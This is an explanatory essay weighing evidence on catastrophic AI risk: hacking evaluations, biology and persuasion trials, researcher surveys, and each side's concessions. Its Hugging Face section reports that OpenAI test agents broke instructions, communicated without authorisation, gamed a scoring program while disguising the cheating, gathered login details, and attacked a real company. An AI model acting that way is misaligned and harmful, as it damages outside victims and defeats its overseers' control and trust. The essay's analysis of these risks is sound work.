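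Proponents see a warning in the same results. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls them an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Yudkowsky goes much further in a post that Understanding AI quotes. He says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and he compares Alpöge's announcement to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

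Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that the skill will carry over to fields that matter for a takeover, and a proof about prime numbers cannot show that it will. But the critics' explanation also weakens their own position, because if models succeed wherever a developer can check the answers automatically, then models are limited by which answers can be checked that way rather than by what humans have already written. These results contradict the claim that a language model only repeats what people know.

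Quick checks are also useful after training, because they let users discard a model's failures. A model with one good idea in ten would be far more useful in mathematics, where a computer can rule out the nine bad ones overnight, than in drug design, if each idea takes six months to test. Testing ten drug designs in succession would take five years, and testing them together would take ten times the laboratory space.

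Mathematical proofs are also becoming faster to check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September a large group of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. There is no comparable shortcut for finding out how a virus spreads or how a government will react to a threat.

Some evidence suggests that AI can do mathematics without a formal check. More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof, so the model or the people who prepared the release had to judge them in some other way. If most turn out to be correct, AI can produce sound arguments in a field where one mistake invalidates the whole argument. That would be a reason to expect some success in theoretical physics or economics, where much of the work is also long reasoning, but a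 weaker reason to expect it in laboratory biology, where a flawless argument can fail because of a fact nobody has measured.

ARC-AGI-3 adds a different kind of evidence because the player has to discover the goal as well as reach it. Astra formed theories about unfamiliar games and tested them in few moves, a skill that would be useful almost anywhere. But a careless experiment in these games loses a turn at worst, and nobody tries to deceive the player. An AI seeking power over people would face opponents who hide information and change their behaviour when they notice what it is doing.

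Some dangerous work, such as hacking and parts of AI research, gives results almost as quickly as mathematics does. If skill spreads first to fields with fast and reliable checks, it should reach these areas well before it reaches the engineering of new weapons or the manipulation of governments.

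## Security incidents and trials of harmful use

Nobody has seen an AI cause a catastrophe, so the evidence consists of simulated attacks, real break-ins that did limited damage, and trials that measure how much models help or influence people. These cases can show whether harm requires an ability that a model never learned in training, or only a familiar one used reliably and on a large scale. Some of the clearest evidence of dangerous skill comes from hacking, where a model gets feedback almost as quickly as in mathematics.

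### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The full attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

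A newer version of Mythos Preview finished one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With so few attempts, if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. But it also finished a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the improvement is probably real.

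A small gain in reliability, without any new kind of skill, could account for much of the improvement. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard steps and a single failure ends it. Raising a model's success rate at each step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would then double the share of attacks it completes, from 3 in 10 (0.963³² ≈ 0.30) to 6 in 10. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again, so these figures are only an illustration.

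The attack consisted of work that human professionals already do. Adapting known methods to a particular network takes some out-of-distribution generalisation, but only about as much as a competent employee needs. Further training probably mattered more than this generalisation. No model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time.

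The simulation was easier than a real attack. The institute gave the model access to the network at the start and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker with a higher limit might do better.

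Taking over one small company would not be a catastrophe, but a criminal whose attacks succeed 30 percent of the time can repeat them against other poorly defended companies. To cause harm on a vast scale, the criminal would have to succeed against either a great many such companies or a few targets that millions of people depend on, and those few are more likely to have defenders.

### The Hugging Face incident

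In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI had not given them internet access, and they were supposed to work separately.

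METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the incident with the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal model, which OpenAI describes as a research prototype not intended for release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

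According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of tasks the specified flaw cannot produce the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from that group. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scoring program did not check how an agent got its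 flag. But they had found the ExploitGym paper, which describes such a check, and they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

Early accounts, such as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, described the attack as a search for the answer key, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Redwood Research and METR examined the reasoning that 100 agents wrote down when they joined the attack at its peak. Ninety-seven mentioned learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 mentioned shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The motives overlapped, which may be why OpenAI still lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver.

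These counts are uncertain. The investigators had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify it and did not check the classifications carefully. The model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators warn that its classifications often reflected the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

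### Which abilities were new

An outside expert told Scientific American that the attack involved no wholly new method of hacking. He found it notable that the agents combined several weaknesses and kept going into a live system. Some of those weaknesses were previously unknown, so the agents cannot have memorised them. But security researchers practise and write about looking for unknown flaws, so a model can learn that skill in training. Using it to find a flaw that nobody has described is a modest form of out-of-distribution generalisation.

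OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to other agents through a dedicated tool. It believes the unauthorised communication between agents began when this training generalised to agents that did not have the tool. The skill carried over without the limits on when to use it, much as in the experiments on goal misgeneralisation.

By July, however, the behaviour was not new. The first such message that OpenAI found dates from a training run on 12 May. Unauthorised communication and complex forms of cheating both became more common during a run that contributed to the internal model, and the training then reinforced the cheating. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, including any that its developers have not noticed. Developers may therefore not know what they have trained a model to do, so it is not very reassuring that the model does only that.

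Working together, the agents achieved things that METR believes none of them could have done alone. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments that could help the rest. The agents had different tasks, and their instructions did not mention cooperation, but they still formed a common project. This gives some support to the weakest premise of Karnofsky's argument from numbers, that copies of a model would work together against people's wishes.

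The circumstances made cooperation easier than it would be in a conflict with humanity. The agents were all trying to fool the same scoring program, and the group was active for only a little over three days before many members stopped running, probably because something outside the group shut them down. They still got in each other's way and acted on mistaken theories. A few refused to take part after recognising the project as hacking, and at least one took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Karnofsky's scenario would require copies to stay united for much longer while people actively tried to divide them.

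### Did the agents go rogue?

Critics see the incident as a badly run test. In the Los Angeles Times column, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* also disputes the "rogue AI" description. In an article from VUB, a Brussels university, Professor Ann Dooms argues that OpenAI encouraged people to see the models as the main actors. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* repeats a suggestion that the communication was somewhat predictable because the model was reportedly tuned to cooperate. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

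On this reading, the agents were working on a test that people had set them, using known methods, after people had left out the usual safeguards. OpenAI's later experiments support the point about safeguards. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI ran them with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both findings come from OpenAI itself, which by then knew what to look for.

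But the agents broke their instructions, which ruled out other ways of getting the flag, and some of them wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway. The incident is also just as relevant to future risk if people were to blame. If safety depends on every company setting up every test correctly, it will sometimes fail because people make mistakes, and more capable models will be able to do more damage when it does.

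People who fear a catastrophe reply that this is the kind of harm they predicted. Newport quotes the Associated Press as calling it a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of such harm for years. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used and who was one of METR's investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The case for catastrophic risk never depended on the AI being malicious. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is accurate if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model developed malicious goals of its own.

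The incident fits well with one part of the takeover argument, the claim that an AI with almost any goal will gather resources. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. But some agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for others, which is evidence against the argument's claim about self-preservation. That evidence is weak for agents that still have something to gain, because an agent that can no longer pass its test has little reason to keep running. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of their deception was aimed at the scoring program.

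Both sides largely agree about the facts but disagree about whether better test conditions will be enough as models improve, a question that one incident cannot settle. Big Technology takes a middle position, calling the fear of AI killing everyone speculative but unwise to dismiss.

Other organisations besides OpenAI were affected. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had hacked outside companies during tests. Anthropic blamed human error involving a partner. In August, the AI Security Institute said that agents in its own tests had created fake online identities to gain improper access to real people and companies. These cases show that agents can cause real harm without superhuman skill and without being asked to attack the victim. They all happened during security tests, some with normal protections switched off, so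 they are not evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

If skill spreads first to fields where results can be checked quickly, models should be less helpful in a laboratory than on a computer network. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help novices, which is what the misuse argument is about. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading language models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

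The participants received goals but no instructions. The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that carries a gene into cells. The judges did not know who had used a model. Four of the participants with models (5.2 percent) completed all three parts, compared with five of those without (6.6 percent).

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 40 percent of the model group and 19 percent of the internet group to finish. With completion rates this low, they would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

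Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group got that far. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could modestly reduce the chance of success or more than double it. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparison.

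The procedures in the trial were already known, so the models did not have to invent anything. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not know enough to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques. The models' main shortcomings were that they gave unreliable answers and taught practical skills poorly. A developer could improve both without giving a model any knowledge that experts lack.

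Hong and colleagues acknowledge that, for several reasons, the trial is a poor guide to the worst case. The models are more than a year old, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. An attacker could work longer hours, get help from other people, or already have some training. But an attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the separate tasks into one project, none of which the participants had to do.

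The trial measured the average effect on 153 people, most of them students, but a catastrophe might depend on the most capable person among thousands who try. A few people could benefit greatly even if the average benefit is small, and a trial of this size would probably not detect that. The result is still useful evidence that access to a 2025 model was not enough to turn most novices into competent virologists.

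### Persuasion

Models have a much clearer advantage when the whole task takes place in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted online with either an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something neutral.

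The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows each group's effect in points on the 100-point scale, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

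| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who disagreed with the position at first, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

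This performance is superhuman, at least compared with the people in the experiments, though Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

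Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A model that only recombines what people have written could therefore persuade better than any of those people, because it can produce far more arguments in the same time and the arguments do not need to be original.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about catastrophe. RAND's researchers thought that to cause extinction an AI would need, among other abilities, to be able to win human help, and Karnofsky imagines AI systems persuading people to rent servers for them. But changing a paid volunteer's opinion of a policy in 14 minutes is much easier than persuading an official to break the law. Outside an experiment, people can also end the conversation or ask a colleague for advice.

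The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 from the first three experiments rated their opinions a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

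Because the effect of persuasion fades, a single conversation is a weak way to change how people vote months later, although an AI could hold many conversations with the same person. Fading matters less when someone has to act only once, such as by approving a payment or giving away a password. The donors had already given their money by the time the effect on them wore off.

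## Surveys of researchers and what each side concedes

Trials of current models can't show what later ones will do, so both sides also appeal to what AI researchers expect. Critics can cite a survey in which most researchers doubted that current methods would lead to general intelligence. People who fear a catastrophe can point to another, in which the median researcher put the probability of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 percent. These views are consistent, and many researchers seem to hold both.

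### Doubts about scaling

The critics' figure comes from a survey of AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for its report on the state of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered the question, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

Press reports such as Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* describe this as 76 percent of 475 respondents, but 475 is the number of people who took the survey, and they chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If a similar share answered the questions on general intelligence, the 76 percent is a share of between 150 and 260 people. Two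 thirds of those who took the survey worked mainly in universities, and about a fifth were students.

The question also does not specify what counts as a current approach. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning was new when the panel worked, between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and some respondents may have included it while others did not. A respondent can also doubt one method and still think machines could get there with another. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 percent thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. These respondents think the field needs a different mix of methods, which a company could start using at any time.

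Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that scaling, the method most companies have invested in, will work, but he also fears what will happen if some method does. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports his criticism of the vast investments in scaling. He also co-chaired the AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety, which presents losing control as the obvious danger of building machines more capable than people.

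### Putting a number on extinction

The other figure comes from a survey led by Katja Grace at the research group AI Impacts. Grace also made the three-premise argument about superhuman AI discussed earlier. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

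One question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the previous round. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

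The survey question combines extinction and permanent loss of control, which need different evidence. A respondent who thinks AI could never kill everyone, but sees a 10 percent chance that people will gradually and permanently lose control, should answer 10 percent. The result therefore can't be compared with RAND's study, which covered only extinction and could not rule it out.

The average for the whole field could be much lower. Nobody knows what the nine in ten who did not reply would have said, but if they had averaged 5 percent, the average for everyone invited would be about 6 percent (0.1 × 18.3 + 0.9 × 5). The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard, an extreme case of selection, averaged 50.5 percent on a similar question before the event began. AI Impacts' sample is much broader, though it probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish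 less at these venues.

Wording also has a large effect. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys, and adds that the people who respond may be unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve.

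Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, refused to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the survey's questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace replies to critics of the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying that misconceptions have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is.

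The results were very different when researchers were asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,718 answers in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (about 11 percent) and misuse (10 percent), while 4 percent named alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a normal technology whose dangers come mainly from how people use it.

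That conclusion is reasonable as a description of priorities, but it is weak evidence about probabilities. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about fraud that is already happening. The researchers who named malicious use may also have meant anything from fake reviews to a pandemic.

### The forecasting panel of 2026

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is the most recent of the large surveys and the most precise in defining general intelligence. It covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. To meet the survey's definition, a system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation,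 on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Treating the experts' medians as one person's forecast gives about a 40 percent chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

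This system would not be superhuman in the sense of outperforming the best people, and a developer might produce it entirely through further training. It is close to what Karnofsky's argument from numbers requires, an AI that can do any remote job. The forecast is therefore more relevant to that argument than to the sharp left turn, in which one system suddenly gains capabilities far beyond its training.

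Part of the forecast may already be too cautious. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3.1 hours. This is a single measure of software work, and the panel's date for general intelligence depends on many other kinds of work.

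The institute also asked what would enable or block general intelligence by 2040. This is close to the critics' question about the limits of training, but it concerns whether the technology will arrive, not whether it will be dangerous.

### Doubting the method and fearing the outcome

None of these surveys reports whether researchers think catastrophic risk depends on models going beyond their training. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so combining them can't establish, for example, that the 76 percent who doubt scaling are the people who gave low probabilities of extinction.

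Even a single survey with both results would not show whether fear of extinction is more common among researchers who doubt scaling or among those who don't. Suppose that 76 of 100 researchers doubt scaling and 51 of the same 100 give extinction at least a 10 percent chance. Those 51 could include all 24 researchers who don't doubt scaling and only 27 of the doubters, or they could all be doubters.

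Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about both AI capabilities and catastrophic risk. Only 27 percent agreed that existing methods can produce general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, but 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least half of the respondents therefore accepted the concern without agreeing that existing methods are enough. The table gives average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

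| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The two beliefs seem related, since the safety researchers were both more worried and more confident in existing methods. But there were only about ten of them, most recruited through an AI safety fellowship. The second statement is also mild, because a person can want researchers to think about a risk while considering it small. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

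Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the safety literature. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that most goals give an AI reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown, were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since people already worried about the risks have more reason to read about them.

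Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another said it was the belief that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. The two would probably agree about the limits of language models but disagree about whether those limits are reassuring.

A smaller, newer survey defines general intelligence partly as the ability to do tasks different from those a system was originally trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. About 52 percent thought that reaching general intelligence would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 22 percent thought it already existed. The survey also found that 64 percent considered it at least somewhat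 plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. At least 16 of the 103 must therefore have thought both that a breakthrough is needed and that the danger is plausible. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it again shows that researchers can hold both views.

### Why forecasters disagreed

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on the danger of AI in the spring of 2023 and asked them why they disagreed. The concerned participants were experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

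Weeks of reading and argument hardly changed these numbers. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in an article excerpted by Ethical Psychology, infers that neither a lack of information nor unfamiliarity with the other side's case explains the groups' disagreement. If either did, so much reading and argument should have changed the numbers more.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The median estimate for that period was 30 percent among the sceptics and 40 percent among the concerned group. These estimates covered a large fall in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon a catastrophe would happen and how severe it would be.

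The institute found that the groups also disagreed because they had different expectations about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Only the first depends much on whether models can go beyond their training. A sceptic who became convinced that they can would still have the other three reasons for a low estimate.

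The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the twenty-point gap between the two sides by only about one percentage point. The project took place before the mathematical results and the break-in at Hugging Face, so the same people might answer differently now. But its results give little reason to expect that another impressive or failing test score would lead the two sides to agree.

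### What critics concede

Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models can't generalise systematically, but he has never treated this as a reason not to worry about AI. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in March 2023 when GPT-4 was new, he repeated his view that language models have little to do with general intelligence, but added that "you don't have to be superintelligent to create serious problems". He was worried about mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that are widely used and connected to other software. He argued that power matters most and often comes from access, so a fool with nuclear codes could do more damage than a genius without them.

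He thought it possible that terrorists could use language models to start a nuclear war or spread pathogens worse than Covid-19, killing a great many people but not wiping out humanity. He refused to estimate the probability, except to say it was not zero.

These concessions are about current language models. Marcus separately conceded that future systems might be even harder to control, and he agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that it was reasonable to start worrying about them. He did not concede that language models would become those systems, and he saw no immediate prospect of machines that rapidly improve themselves. In 2026 he praised a model's result in geometry, but that concession was limited to mathematics.

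Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, went further in 2025. She and her co-authors argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as people give agents more control. The argument applies to agents built from today's models and doesn't require them to understand anything. An unreliable agent with access to a bank account supports it more strongly than a reliable one does.

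Melanie Mitchell concedes less. She blames the Hugging Face incident on the people who ran the tests, not on the models, but her explanation still implies that current models can do real damage when people fail to contain them. The Bath and Darmstadt researchers also allow that people can misuse language models, and the later theory that Tayyar Madabushi helped develop excludes agents and models with tools.

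All of these critics could therefore accept the arguments about misuse and careless delegation without changing their minds about how language models work. A smaller group claims that the criticism shows AI is harmless, as do some people who repeat the criticism without its qualifications.

### What proponents concede

Yudkowsky and Soares, who give the most alarming forecasts, don't claim to know that language models can surpass human science. In *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, they say of automating scientific and technological progress, "We don't know whether they can or can't." They also describe the models as having sparks of generality within a "giant pile of shallow 'instincts'", and a critic might describe them similarly.

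This concession concerns only language models. Their book's conclusion is about any superhuman AI built with methods like today's, so it would still apply if language models stopped improving and something else replaced them. The concession does weaken any claim that the danger is near. If a critic could show that language models will never automate science, the danger would be further away, though nobody could say by how much.

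*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) examines the claim that AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones and seek power to achieve them, and calls the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". It found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing. The review found few examples of goal misgeneralisation, and these were open to interpretation and harmless in themselves. It found no public examples of an AI system seeking power for a misaligned goal.

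Hadshar interviewed six researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk and none of whom were sceptics. Most still regarded the evidence as at least somewhat speculative. One said the best objection they had heard was that such evidence is weaker than what governments normally require before adopting very expensive policies. Several said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern and that they relied more on conceptual arguments. Their position is hard to refute because they did not expect current systems to show the behaviour, but for the same reason a lack of examples was never strong evidence for it.

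Some of the missing examples have since appeared. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agents gathered login details for their group. This fits the review's description of misaligned power-seeking, because the agents were seeking unauthorised resources for an aim their developers did not intend. If OpenAI is right about how the agents began to communicate, a skill that generalised without its intended limits has also contributed to real harm.

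The incident does not show that AI systems will try to disempower humanity, since the agents were trying to pass a test. But there are now a few small-scale examples where before there were "no public examples". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged that models were not yet capable enough for a loss of control, but it did not extend that concession to later models.

Proponents who work at AI companies also have a conflict of interest, which some of them admit. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom speak openly about human extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade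 says its sample is not representative, since it found people through its own contacts and most of those who agreed to be interviewed had something to say.

### Disagreements that remain

Given these concessions, both sides largely agree that people can do serious harm with models that have no new kind of intelligence. Marcus and Hendrycks, who disagree about much else, both describe terrorists using chatbots. They can still disagree about how much a model adds to what an attacker could find without it, but researchers could measure that in trials with current models.

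Disagreement about future systems is harder to resolve. Marcus thinks general intelligence needs ideas that language models lack. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure about language models, but expect somebody to build superhuman AI if nobody stops them. Showing that models generalise poorly would support Marcus's view of language models without weakening the expectation that superhuman AI will be built some other way. If a model made discoveries in every science, that would refute Marcus, but it would not show that the model had harmful goals. Svarc's objection to the takeover argument starts from this gap between capability and harmful goals.

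People also disagree about who has the burden of proof, and could do so even if they agreed on every experimental result about what models can do. Hadshar argues that being unable to rule out an existential risk is itself a cause for serious concern. Many of the sceptics in the forecasting project distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning about unprecedented events, and started from how rarely predicted disasters happen. Someone who shares Hadshar's view will want strong precautions even at a 1 percent risk, while someone who shares the sceptics' view will want to see the danger develop further first.
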